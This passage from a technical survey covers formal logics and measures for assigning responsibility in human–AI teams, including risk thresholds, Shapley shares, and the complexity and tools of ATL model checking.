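The drones illustrate how such a conflict can arise. One might require that somebody bear some responsibility for every avoidable collision, and also that nobody bear any for a choice that was as good as every alternative, given what they knew. Both requirements are attractive, but here the first implies that at least one drone bears some responsibility and the second implies that neither does. Anyone who adopts a numerical measure has to decide whether it is worse to hold nobody responsible for a harm or to blame someone who had no reason to act differently.

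### How people divide responsibility

The formal shares depend only on what agents can do, so replacing a human with an AI system that has the same options does not change them. Such a replacement does, however, change how people judge responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's teammate was either another human or an AI system doing the same work, and the story did not indicate which of the two was at fault. Participants then rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, imagining themselves in that role in some studies and judging another person in others.

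| Study and condition | Participants in study | Human paired with AI | Human paired with human | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: judging oneself | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: judging another, serious harm | 602 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: judging another, minor harm | 602 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: judging oneself | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: judging another | 601 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
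| 4: judging oneself | 601 | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to the human paired with an AI system in every comparison, by 7 to 14 points. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to shift blame. The consistency is fairly persuasive, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and all four used imagined cases about bank loans.

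Their explanation is that people see AI systems as less autonomous because instructions and guardrails limit what the systems can do. The data supported this explanation, but not the alternatives that people see AI as lacking a mind or that working with AI threatens their self-worth.

If this is right, people may be applying something like the "could have done otherwise" test to a model in which the AI has fewer real options. We can represent this view in the coding team by treating C and R as parts of the environment that could only have done what they did. Under Rule 1, H's share of the power to prevent the harm rises from one third to one, because H can still veto the change. Under Rule 2, it falls from one sixth to zero, because R's approval ships the change whatever H does.

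Seeing the AI as constrained justifies giving the human more responsibility only if the human could still have stopped the harm. The bank stories left it unclear whether the human could. An experiment in which participants know the approval rule could show whether they consider the human's actual control or hold the human responsible simply for being the only human on the team.

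## Responsibility for raising a risk

Real reviewers, human or AI, miss some risky changes however carefully they look, so more care makes a harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. The prevention tests so far don't account for this, because they only check whether R or H could have stopped the harm.

### When no action removes the danger

Gladyshev and colleagues describe a health-care agent that chooses one of three treatments for a patient. The patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. Suppose the agent chooses A and the patient dies. The agent could not have been certain to prevent the death, because every treatment carried some risk. The model also doesn't determine whether this patient would have survived with C, with everything else held fixed. The agent therefore passes neither prevention test, although it chose the worst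 treatment.

Under the prevention tests, the same decision can also make an agent responsible or not, depending on luck. The self-driving car discussed earlier, from the same article, has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up and none if it stops. If the car speeds up and has an accident, it is responsible because it could have stopped, but if no accident happens, there is no harm for it to be responsible for.

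The law sometimes punishes people for creating a risk, even if no harm follows. *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) cites endangerment offences such as leaving very young children alone at home. In the paper's main example, Alice has been drinking at a party. She has a 1% chance of an accident if she takes a taxi and a 5% chance if she drives, and the acceptable limit is 2%. She is responsible for exceeding the limit if she drives, even if she gets home safely, but not if she takes a taxi, even if it crashes. Most legal systems still punish a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than one who doesn't, so it seems best to treat responsibility for a risk as an addition to responsibility for the harm.

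### Three definitions

To express these verdicts, a logic has to keep a record of the risk after the outcome is known. Gladyshev and colleagues attach to each state the probabilities of all the results that the actions that led to it could have had. If the patient takes treatment A and survives, "the probability of death is 55%" is still true in the resulting state.

Write $\Pr(\varphi)$ for this probability. As before, $Y$ means "one step ago", and $E_G[\delta_G]$ means that every member of $G$ knows what the joint action $\delta_G$ would ensure. The three definitions are:

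- Exceeding a limit $\alpha$: the risk is above $\alpha$, and $G$ knew how to keep it at or below $\alpha$.

$$\Pr(\varphi) > \alpha \,\wedge\, Y\exists\delta_G\,E_G[\delta_G]\Pr(\varphi) \le \alpha$$

- Failing to minimise the risk: $G$ knew how to make the risk lower than it is.

$$\exists r\,\bigl(\Pr(\varphi) \ge r \,\wedge\, Y\exists\delta_G\,E_G[\delta_G]\Pr(\varphi) < r\bigr)$$

- Increasing the risk: the risk is higher than it was a step ago, and $G$ knew how to avoid an increase.

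$$\exists r\,\bigl(\Pr(\varphi) > r \,\wedge\, Y(\Pr(\varphi) = r \wedge \exists\delta_G\,E_G[\delta_G]\Pr(\varphi) \le r)\bigr)$$

Each definition also requires that no smaller group could have done the same. The table shows when the car is responsible under each definition and under the ordinary test of guaranteed prevention.

| What happened | Guaranteed prevention | Exceeded a 0.001% limit | Failed to minimise | Increased the risk |
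|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept its speed, no accident | no | no | yes | no |
| kept its speed, accident | yes | no | yes | no |
| sped up, no accident | no | yes | yes | yes |
| sped up, accident | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| stopped | no | no | no | no |

None of the three new verdicts depends on whether an accident occurred. The second definition is too strict for ordinary driving, since every car that isn't parked counts as responsible under it. It works well for the treatments, where it makes the agent responsible for choosing A or B. The third definition suits the car but doesn't make the agent responsible for prescribing any of the treatments, because even treatment A is slightly better than no treatment. It is also lenient towards anyone who has already created a danger. A car that sped up a minute ago and keeps going at that speed isn't responsible under this definition, because it is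 not increasing the risk any further.

Under the first definition, responsibility depends on the limit. With a limit of 20%, the agent is responsible for choosing A or B. With a limit of 5%, it is never responsible, because no treatment would have met the limit.

### The two reviewers

Suppose C has written a risky change and Rule 1 applies, so the change ships only if both reviewers miss the risk. R misses 20% of risky changes in quick mode and 5% in thorough mode. H misses 50% when working normally and 20% when careful. If their errors are independent, the risk of harm is the product of their miss rates.

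| | H works normally | H is careful |
|---|---|---|
| **R in quick mode** | 10% (actual) | 4% |
| **R in thorough mode** | 2.5% | 1% |

R was in quick mode and H was working normally, so the risk was 10%. By switching modes, R alone could have guaranteed a risk of at most 2.5%, H alone at most 4%, and the two together 1%. If the reviewers know these rates, the groups responsible for exceeding a limit are as follows.

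| Limit | Responsible groups |
|---|---|
| 10% or higher | none, because the risk is within the limit |
| 5% | R alone; H alone |
| 3% | R alone |
| 1.5% | R and H together |
| below 1% | none, because no group could have met the limit |

As the limit gets stricter, H stops being responsible first, then the pair becomes responsible instead of R, and finally nobody is responsible. Under the second definition, R, H and the pair are all responsible, because each could have brought the risk below some level that no smaller group could have reached. The third definition requires a starting risk, and the modeller must choose either the risk with no review or the risk from the reviewers' usual modes.

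These definitions share a weakness with guaranteed prevention. Suppose H had been careful but R had stayed in quick mode, giving a risk of 4%. With a limit of 1.5%, the pair would still be responsible, although H did everything H could. If we instead hold H's mode fixed, R alone is responsible, because thorough mode would have reduced the risk to 1%.

Under Rule 2, a risky change ships if either reviewer misses it, so the same modes give a risk of 60%, and even the best modes give 24%. H also becomes the more powerful reviewer, since H alone could have reduced the risk to 36%, but R alone only to 52.5%. Under Rule 1, a reviewer's power depends on how far it can cut its rate of misses, which R can divide by four. Under Rule 2, it depends on how far the reviewer can raise its rate of catches, which H can raise from 50% to 80%.

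### Probabilistic ATL

Probabilistic ATL, which Chen and Lu proposed in 2007, can express what these groups are able to do. Its transition function gives a probability for each possible next state, and its strategies may choose actions at random. Mu and Najib define its main operator in this way, here in the notation used for ATL above:

$$q \models \langle\langle A\rangle\rangle P_{\le p}[\psi] \iff \text{some strategy of } A \text{ keeps the probability of } \psi \text{ at or below } p, \text{ whatever the others do}$$

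The bound can also be a minimum. In the example, $\langle\langle R\rangle\rangle P_{\le 0.025}[\bigcirc\text{harm}]$ is true at the moment of review, but the same formula with H in place of R is false. Ordinary ATL can express only that R and H together cannot rule out the harm.

The operator also covers risks that build up over time, since $\Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{harm}$ means that harm occurs within $k$ steps. If 20 risky changes arrive one after another, R can keep the risk from each at 2.5%, which meets a limit of 3% every time, but the chance of at least one harm is about 40%. Even with both reviewers in their best modes, it is about 18%. A company that sets a limit for each decision should therefore also set one for the whole period.

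### Degrees of responsibility

*Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) extends a version of probabilistic ATL with Parker and colleagues' active, passive and contributive responsibility, and defines a degree for each. The degree of active responsibility is the share of histories with the outcome that fit the agent's actual actions, or zero if the outcome was unavoidable. The paper measures this share by counting histories (*proportional*), adding up their probabilities (*probabilistic*), or using the rate at which the number of histories grows with their length (*entropy*).

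The paper illustrates the measures with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate with probability 3/4 and defect with probability 1/4 in every round. In one case, the outcome is that player 2 cooperates in some round, whether or not player 1 does. Player 1 defects in the round when this happens. Player 1's degree of active responsibility is 1/2 by the proportional measure, because the outcome can occur with player 1 cooperating or defecting. It is 1/4 by the probabilistic measure, because player 1 defects with probability 1/4.

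Neither figure is convincing. "Both cooperate or only player 2 does" means that player 2 cooperates, which player 1 cannot influence. By Mu and Oren's own yes-or-no definition, player 1 has no active responsibility, so a sound measure should give zero.

They add entropy because probabilities are uninformative over long periods. Compare the condition that the players make the same choice in every round with the condition that they differ at least once in every 100 rounds. If all four pairs of choices are equally likely, the probability of keeping up either condition tends to zero as the game goes on, although the second is far easier to meet. The entropy of a set of histories $L$ is

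$$\mathcal{H}(L) = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{\log_2(1 + |L_n|)}{n}$$

where $|L_n|$ is the number of histories of length $n$ in the set. The whole game has an entropy of 2, because there are four pairs of choices in each round. The first condition leaves two pairs and has an entropy of 1, and the second has an entropy of about 1.99. So the measure does separate the two conditions. However, it counts a very unlikely history the same as a likely one, which makes it a poor guide to a risk that depends on how often reviewers make mistakes.

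*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares the measures over 20 rounds of the same game. The results differ, and Mu and Oren take this to show that the measures are important. But the difference doesn't establish which measure, if any, captures responsibility correctly.

### Agents that try to avoid responsibility

A designer can also use these degrees of responsibility to influence what agents do. In *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) give each agent a utility that combines its expected reward with a penalty for its degrees of active and passive responsibility. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

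In an example from Mu and colleagues, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two agents, who collide if both try to catch it. If neither tries, the ball falls. An agent's degree of passive responsibility for a collision is the probability-weighted share of collision-free outcomes that it could have reached by changing only its own action. If each agent tries to catch the ball half the time, this degree is one third. When the agents care only about avoiding responsibility for a collision or a fallen ball, one equilibrium is for agent 1 to catch and agent 2 not to.

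The reverse arrangement would avoid collisions and drops equally well, so the agents can't determine from the penalty who should catch. The two drones had the same problem. Rewards could settle it here, because agent 1 earns more by catching and agent 2 earns more by leaving the ball.

### Dividing an avoidable risk

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a risk. In one example, two cars approach a junction on an icy road, and they crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash.

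The value of a coalition is the lowest risk that is possible if its members do what they actually did and everyone else tries to prevent the crash. This is 100% for both cars together, 60% for car 1, 20% for car 2 and 12% for the empty coalition. The shares are then

$$\text{car 1: } \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64 \qquad \text{car 2: } \tfrac12(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

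The two cars' shares of responsibility add up to 0.88 instead of 1, because a 12% risk would have remained if both cars had braked. Leaving out this unavoidable risk seems right. Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work, which is reasonable if the road conditions explain the difference. But an owner who lets a car's brakes wear out also reduces that car's share, unless the model includes maintenance as an earlier action.

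The two reviewers under Rule 1 are in the same position as the cars. Nine percentage points of the 10% risk were avoidable, and the method assigns 5.25 of them to R and 3.75 to H. If the analysis starts when C writes the change, the whole risk was avoidable, and the shares are 4.75 points for C, 3 for R and 2.25 for H.

Mu and Najib also study equilibria in which agents lose utility in proportion to their shares. Suppose a company fines each reviewer one unit per percentage point of their share, thorough mode takes R one unit of effort, and being careful takes H two. R does better in thorough mode whatever H does. But once R is thorough, H's share when working normally is only 1.5 points, which isn't worth two units of effort to avoid, so the risk stays at 2.5%. If R could only work in quick mode, H would be careful in order to avoid a 6-point share. A better AI reviewer can therefore weaken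 the human reviewer's incentive to check.

Mu and Najib state that an agent's share for "one outcome or another" is never larger than the sum of its shares for the two outcomes, and that a share never falls when the description of an avoidable outcome becomes broader. Both statements seem to be wrong. Suppose an agent can store two customers' data on one server or on two, and each server independently has a 10% chance of failing. Each customer faces a 10% risk either way, so the agent's share for each customer's loss is zero. If the agent uses two servers, the chance that at least one customer loses data is 19%, when it could have been 10%. Its share for "one customer or the other loses data" is therefore 9 points, though its two separate shares are zero. If the agent uses one server, its share for "both lose data" is also 9 points, but its share for the broader "the first customer loses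 data" is zero. As with the prevention tests, an investigator should settle the wording of the harm first.

### Who sets the limit

Gladyshev and colleagues consider fixed limits useful but limited, because legal doctrines and endangerment offences usually don't specify a probability. In practice, a company or regulator would have to choose the limit, and that choice can determine who is responsible. With a limit of 3%, H is not responsible, and with a limit of 1.5%, neither reviewer is individually responsible. Anyone who sets the limit after an incident can choose whom to hold responsible, so it should be set before launch. Someone should also check that the team can meet it, because a limit below 1% looks strict but makes the reviewers responsible neither individually nor as a pair.

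Limits on different risks can conflict. In an example from the 2023 article by Gladyshev and colleagues, an agent can remove either of two risks only by making the other certain, or it can accept a 50% chance of each. If the limit for each risk is zero, every choice exceeds at least one limit that the agent could have met, and accepting the 50% chances exceeds both.

The other two definitions also involve such judgments. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance to the second one, so that an agent is responsible only if its choice is riskier than the safest option by more than a set amount. With a tolerance of 25 percentage points, the health-care agent would be responsible for choosing treatment A but not B. Their logic also allows only a finite set of probabilities, which they compare to categories such as "low, medium, high". If 4% and 10% both counted as "medium", H could not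 lower the risk category by being careful, and so would no longer be responsible for failing to lower it.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The miss rates in the example would have to come from tests. Suppose testers give R 50 changes they know are risky, and R misses 10 of them in quick mode. The best estimate of its miss rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If H had been careful, the risk would have been between about 2% and 7%, so the test doesn't establish whether H alone could have met a limit of 5%. If the reviewers tend to miss the same changes, the risk is even higher.

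Under the definitions of Gladyshev and colleagues, H is responsible only if H *knew* that being careful would be enough. H could not have known this from the test, so the uncertainty excuses H, even though an investigator who uses only the best estimate will find H responsible. If the company never tests R, H is excused indefinitely. To prevent this, the company has to make someone answerable for the testing.

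Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) bases a group's blame on a probability distribution over causal models, then uses the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals. An investigator can therefore weight each plausible miss rate instead of picking one. This is fairer to H, but somebody has to justify the weights.

When nobody can justify the probabilities, one can consider the worst case. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) covers games with ambiguity, in which some probabilities are unknown. In one of its voting examples, a group has taken the maximum risk if there is even one way the others might vote in which the group's vote would make an avoidable bad result certain. This approach suits a designer who wants to know how badly a choice could turn out, but it seems too harsh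 for assigning blame, since almost any choice is dangerous in some conceivable case.

More testing would often be better than any of these methods. About 250 test changes would narrow the interval for R's miss rate to roughly 15–25%, which would be just enough to establish that H could have met the 5% limit alone.

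## The cost of model checking

A person can work out by hand, in a few minutes, who could have prevented a harm in a team of three. Larger teams need software, and its running time depends on the logic, on what the agents can see and remember, and on how one measures the size of the model.

### The ATL algorithm

To find the states from which a coalition $A$ can keep harm from ever happening, a checker starts with the harmless states and keeps removing those from which $A$ cannot force the next state to stay in the set:

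$$Q_0 = \text{the harmless states} \qquad Q_{i+1} = Q_i \cap \mathrm{pre}_A(Q_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pre}_A(Q)$ is the set of states in which some joint action of $A$ leads only to states in $Q$. The final set is a *fixpoint*, meaning that another pass would not change it. It contains exactly the states where $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm}$ is true.

Under Rule 2, where either approval ships a change, the algorithm gives these results for three coalitions:

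| Coalition | First pass removes | Second pass removes | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and H | nothing | (not needed) | start, safe change, risky change, no harm |
| H alone | risky change | start | safe change, no harm |
| C alone | risky change | nothing | start, safe change, no harm |

For R and H together, every harmless state stays in the set. At the start they can only wait, but both states that C can bring about are in the set. When a risky change arrives, they can block it together. For H alone, the risky-change state leaves the set because R might approve the change, and then the start leaves because C might write a risky change. For C alone, the start stays because C can write a safe change.

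The algorithm also produces a strategy: in each remaining state, the team takes an action that keeps it inside the set. This strategy depends only on the current state. So when agents can see everything, remembering the past gives a coalition no extra abilities that ATL can express, as Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*. For a goal such as "a safe change eventually ships", the checker instead starts with the goal states and adds states from which the coalition can force its way into the set.

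The checker examines each transition at most once for each part of the formula, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. The coding team has twelve transitions and the formula for R and H has four symbols, so the check is trivial. One run covers every state, so an investigator needs one run per coalition, however long the history is.

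### When agents cannot see everything

The fixpoint method gives wrong answers when agents have limited knowledge. In the earlier example, H is the only approver, cannot recognise risk, and has to avoid both harm and missed safe changes. The algorithm keeps the state with the risky change because H can block it, and the state with the safe change because H can approve it. It therefore returns that H can achieve the goal from the start, although H has no uniform strategy for doing so. The error arises because the algorithm chooses an action for each state separately, while H must choose the same action in all states that look the same to H.

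Checkers therefore search through whole strategies. They pick a uniform strategy, delete the transitions it rules out, and check whether any remaining path leads to failure. Each check is fast, but there may be a great many strategies. An agent with two actions in each of twenty distinguishable situations has $2^{20}$ uniform strategies, or just over a million.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga shorten the search by ignoring the actions a strategy specifies for states it never reaches. Their tool starts with an empty strategy and adds an action only when the team can reach a new state. If the search succeeds, the tool returns the strategy, which an investigator can use to explain what an agent should have done.

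Checking what a coalition can achieve under limited knowledge can be hard even for a single step. According to a correction to the chapter by Bulling and colleagues, this one-step check takes polynomial time for coalitions of one or two agents but is NP-hard for larger ones. Adding a third reviewer to a coalition of two can therefore make the check much harder.

If agents have limited knowledge but remember everything they have seen, model checking is *undecidable*, meaning no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. Dima and Țiplea proved this in 2011, according to Catta, Ferrando and Malvone's *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* (2025). Undecidability is less of an obstacle when investigating an incident that lasted a known number of steps, because each agent had only finitely many strategies for those steps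 and a program could in principle try them all. The difficulty arises with claims that have no time limit, such as "H can keep harm from ever happening", because there is no limit on how much H may need to remember.

### What the complexity classes mean for a user

Even with full information, model checking takes more computation for ATL\* and strategy logic, which are more expressive than ATL. ATL\* lets a formula combine temporal operators freely after a coalition operator. For example, $\langle\langle H\rangle\rangle\Box\Diamond\,\text{audited}$ means that H can ensure that audits keep happening forever, which ATL cannot express. Strategy logic, which names strategies and assigns them to agents, is even more expressive.

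The table combines results from Bulling and colleagues, Catta and colleagues, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli. Model size is the number of transitions in the model. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

| Logic | What agents see and remember | Complexity | What a user should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic and ATL | see everything | P-complete | time proportional to transitions times formula length |
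| ATL | limited knowledge, no memory | $\Delta_2^P$-complete | a search that may cover exponentially many strategies |
| ATL | limited knowledge, full memory | undecidable | some questions that no given program can settle |
| ATL\* | no memory, with or without limited knowledge | PSPACE-complete | modest use of computer memory, but possibly exponential time |
| ATL\* | see and remember everything | 2EXPTIME-complete | a doubly exponential worst case, so short formulas only |
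| Strategy logic, one-goal fragment | see and remember everything | 2EXPTIME-complete | the same |
| Strategy logic | see and remember everything | non-elementary | no fixed tower of exponentials that limits the time |

$\Delta_2^P$ covers problems that a program could solve quickly if it had a perfect solver for NP problems, which are searches whose answers are easy to check. Pilecki and colleagues point out that model checking is NP-complete when the formula contains only one coalition operator and does not negate it. Most questions about who could have prevented a harm have this form.

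The time needed to model-check ATL\* is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For any fixed formula, it is polynomial in the size of the model, though the degree of the polynomial can be very high. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli measured the effect of longer formulas on a model with only about 1,000 states, using a formula that required a counter to reach a series of values. The running time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. At 19 values, every program they used to translate the formula ran out of resources. The formula for "no harm ever occurs" is much shorter, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem for questions about responsibility.

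### Why "polynomial in the model" misleads

Modellers usually describe each agent separately and use software to combine the descriptions, rather than listing transitions one by one. With ten agents, each with ten local states and two actions, the combined model has $10^{10}$ global states and 1,024 transitions from each state, or about $10^{13}$ transitions in all. A program that examined a billion transitions per second would take almost three hours to check each part of a formula, and a plain list of the next states would fill about 50 terabytes. An eleventh agent of the same kind would multiply both figures by twenty.

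Bulling and colleagues show how the complexity of ATL changes with the measure of size:

| Size measured by | ATL, agents see everything | ATL, limited knowledge and no memory |
|---|---|---|
| transitions | P-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |
| global states and agents | $\Delta_3^P$-complete | $\Delta_3^P$-complete |
| agents' local states | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the bottom row, limited knowledge makes the problem easier. In the team of ten, an agent that sees only its own local state has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memoryless strategies. An agent that sees the whole team has $2^{10^{10}}$, a number with about three billion digits. Bulling and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a description that records what each agent sees can be much longer. Even so, assuming that agents have full information can make a large model harder to check.

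### Testing every coalition

Searching for minimal groups multiplies the computation needed, since a team of $n$ agents has $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions, or 1,023 for ten agents.

The power to prevent harm is *monotone*, meaning that adding members to a coalition never removes it. If a coalition can prevent the harm, the checker can skip every larger coalition that contains it, since none of those is minimal. If a coalition cannot, the checker can skip every smaller coalition within it. For the coding team at the start, under Rule 2, the checker can settle all seven coalitions by testing only C, R, H, and the pair of R and H. C can prevent the harm alone, while R and H can prevent it only together.

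Finding *one* minimal group takes few tests, at most eleven for a team of ten agents. The checker starts with the whole team and goes through the members one at a time, removing each one if the rest of the group can still prevent the harm. One pass is enough because a member the group needs will still be needed when the group gets smaller.

Finding *all* the minimal groups can still take many tests. Suppose any five of ten reviewers can stop a harm but no four can. The checker then has to confirm 252 minimal groups and rule out 210 groups of four, which takes at least 462 tests. If the modeller notices that the reviewers are interchangeable, however, one test for each size of coalition is enough.

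Requirements about knowledge can break monotonicity. In the definition by Gladyshev and colleagues, every member of the group must know that its joint action would prevent the outcome. Under Rule 1, if R recognises a risky change, R knows that blocking it avoids a failure, but R and H together do not qualify if H cannot recognise risk. The checker can still skip larger groups once it finds a group that qualifies. But if the whole team does not qualify, the checker can no longer conclude that every smaller group also fails to qualify.

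### What responsibility adds to the cost

For a recorded incident, the tests differ in how much searching they need. Parker and colleagues analyse them for teams that follow fixed plans, using a compact description of what each action does:

- *Prevention with others fixed* is NP-complete. The checker looks for one alternative plan for the agent that would have avoided the outcome.
- *Seeing-to-it* needs at most two such searches. One looks for any joint plan that avoids the outcome, to establish that it was not inevitable. The other looks for a way the other agents could have avoided it while this agent kept to its plan.
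- *Contributive responsibility* may be harder. The checker has to find a coalition whose plans guaranteed the outcome, and there are exponentially many coalitions to try.

Contributive responsibility is easier to check before anyone acts. An agent risks it under a plan exactly when it risks responsibility with the other agents' actions fixed, so anticipating it is NP-complete too. Parker and colleagues also report an NP-completeness result for a different model, from Alechina, Halpern and Logan's *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2017). That paper uses structural causal models to find who is responsible when a joint plan fails, and shows that the problem is NP-complete in general and polynomial in some special cases.

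NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice because good software exists for them. Parker and colleagues show how to pass the work to an ordinary planning program. To check whether an agent could have prevented a harm while everyone else acted as they did, one enters the others' actions and sets "the harm does not occur" as the goal. If the program finds a plan, the agent could have prevented the harm by following it.

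Numerical shares of responsibility are harder to compute than yes-or-no verdicts. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) separates three problems. Deciding whether an agent has any share at all is in NP, because it is enough to find one coalition that gains power when the agent joins. Deciding whether the share reaches a given threshold is NP-hard. Computing the exact share is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

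A Shapley share of the power to prevent a harm is a fraction of joining orders, so an investigator can often estimate it from a random sample of orders instead of calculating it exactly. With 10,000 orders, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, which is accurate enough for dividing a fine. Each order still requires several model-checking runs unless the checker stores earlier results.

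Adding probabilities does not necessarily make model checking harder. Mu and Najib add rewards and degrees of responsibility to probabilistic ATL and prove that model checking stays in PSPACE, the same bound as with rewards alone. They also give a PSPACE method for finding equilibria among agents that weigh reward against responsibility, provided each agent's goal is to reach or avoid certain states. Both results assume memoryless strategies. Gladyshev and colleagues describe model checking for their logic of risk as efficient.

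Auditing a decision procedure before launch is harder than investigating one incident because the audit has to cover every possible course of events. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a procedure avoids diffusion of responsibility is hard even with two agents. It is at least as hard as deciding whether, for every setting of one group of yes-or-no variables, some setting of another group makes a formula true. Computer scientists generally believe that problem is harder than any in NP.

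### Checking requirements before there is a model

All these results apply only once someone has built a model. *Satisfiability*, the separate problem of whether any model makes a formula true, matters to a company that is still writing requirements. For example, the company might require that H alone can prevent harm in the next step, and also that C and R together can force a release in that step even if the release is harmful. No team can meet both requirements, and a satisfiability checker would detect this before anyone built the system.

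| Logic | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Coalition logic | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| STIT for individuals, without temporal operators | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for more |
| STIT with groups | undecidable |

The first result is Pauly's. Bulling and colleagues report the two results for ATL and ATL\*, both of which assume full information and memory. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard proved the results for individual STIT in 2008. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for solutions that may be exponentially long. No program can determine, for every set of requirements in STIT with groups, whether the set is consistent.

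### Tools and measured times

MCMAS is the standard checker for ATL. Like most such tools, it is *symbolic*, meaning it stores a set of states as a compact diagram of yes-or-no tests instead of listing each one. Extensions of MCMAS handle strategy logic. In 2025, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli released ATL\*AS, the first tool for all of ATL\*. VITAMIN, by Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone, is modular so that users can add new logics and kinds of model.

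The table gives some measured times. The first five rows come from tests of ATL\*AS on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the last row comes from Catta and colleagues.

| Tool and method | Problem | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL\*AS, listing every state | counter, finite runs | nearly 500,000 | over 27 hours |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic | counter, finite runs | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |
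| ATL\*AS, symbolic | attack on five servers, finite runs | over 1 million | under 1 hour |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic | six processes sharing a resource, infinite runs | 257 | 21 seconds |
| MCMAS for one-goal strategy logic | six processes sharing a resource, infinite runs | 257 | about 17 hours |
| Catta and colleagues' tool | rovers and mechanics, limited knowledge | about 300 | about 10 minutes |

Running time depends heavily on the method. On the six processes, ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times faster than the MCMAS extension, although both problems belong to the same complexity class. The number of states alone is a poor guide to running time, since a model with 257 states can take longer than one with a million. Finite runs take much less computation to check than infinite ones, which suits incident investigations because the events they examine are finite.

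Ten agents with four or five local states each produce roughly three million states in total. With ten local states each, they produce more than 3,000 times as many. A modeller using today's tools therefore has to limit each agent to a few local states, unless the team has a regular structure that a symbolic tool can exploit.

In the server example, two defenders with a shared budget face one attacker. The tool found that the smallest budget that guarantees a successful defence was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious evidence. A company could use this forward-looking result to see what its defenders need before anyone holds them responsible. But ATL\*AS assumes that agents see everything. To compensate, the modellers allowed defenders to take some actions only when the evidence looked suspicious enough. The defenders' choice among the allowed actions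 could still depend on facts that real defenders couldn't see, so real defenders might need a larger budget.

PRISM-games is the main tool for probabilistic models, such as the one of reviewers with miss rates. It normally requires exact probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends it to accept a range for each probability and compute the result for the worst case. This is useful when a miss rate, such as R's, comes from a small test.

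### Approximations for limited knowledge

Exact checking soon becomes too slow when agents have limited knowledge, and it may never finish if they also have full memory. Many tools therefore compute a *lower bound* and an *upper bound*. The coalition has the ability if the lower bound is true and lacks it if the upper bound is false. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Assuming that the coalition has full information gives a simple upper bound on what it can achieve, which the fast fixpoint algorithm can compute. If R and H could not have prevented a harm even with full information, they could not have prevented it with less. The approximation can therefore show that a coalition was not responsible for a harm, but it cannot show that it was.

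Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, develops tighter bounds for memoryless agents and builds them into a checker called STV. The lower bound is a fixpoint calculation in which agents must keep to the same choice across situations they cannot tell apart. STV also searches for strategies directly and discards any partial strategy that another one dominates. Further methods merge similar states or replace the model of the whole team with a smaller one from one agent's point of view. Kurpiewski tested these methods on drones that monitor air pollution, factory robots and the card game bridge, and on the voting system Selene to check whether someone can coerce voters. The methods were often several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, and some of the models had millions of states.

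For agents with full memory, Catta and colleagues look for parts of the model in which the agents have full information. They solve those parts exactly, label the states with the results, and then check what remains with ordinary temporal logic. A conclusive answer is always correct. On random models with 10 to 50 states, the method was conclusive almost 80% of the time, regardless of how much the agents could see. When the method is inconclusive, the tool can monitor the running system, but monitoring shows only what happened in one run.

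Catta and colleagues compared their method with two others. One limits how many steps agents can remember, and the other simplifies the model and refines it when necessary. In the voting problem, two voters try to avoid punishment by a coercer, who waits several steps before deciding. The rover problem consists of four questions about a rover and its mechanic.

| Problem | Limited memory | Simplify and refine | Parts with full information |
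|---|---|---|---|
| voting, 6 waiting steps | 3–18 seconds | 135 seconds | 55 minutes |
| voting, 10 waiting steps | no answer in 2 hours | 144 seconds | 71 minutes |
| rover, four questions | two answered, each in under a second | three answered, in 2–3 seconds each | all answered, in about a second or less each |

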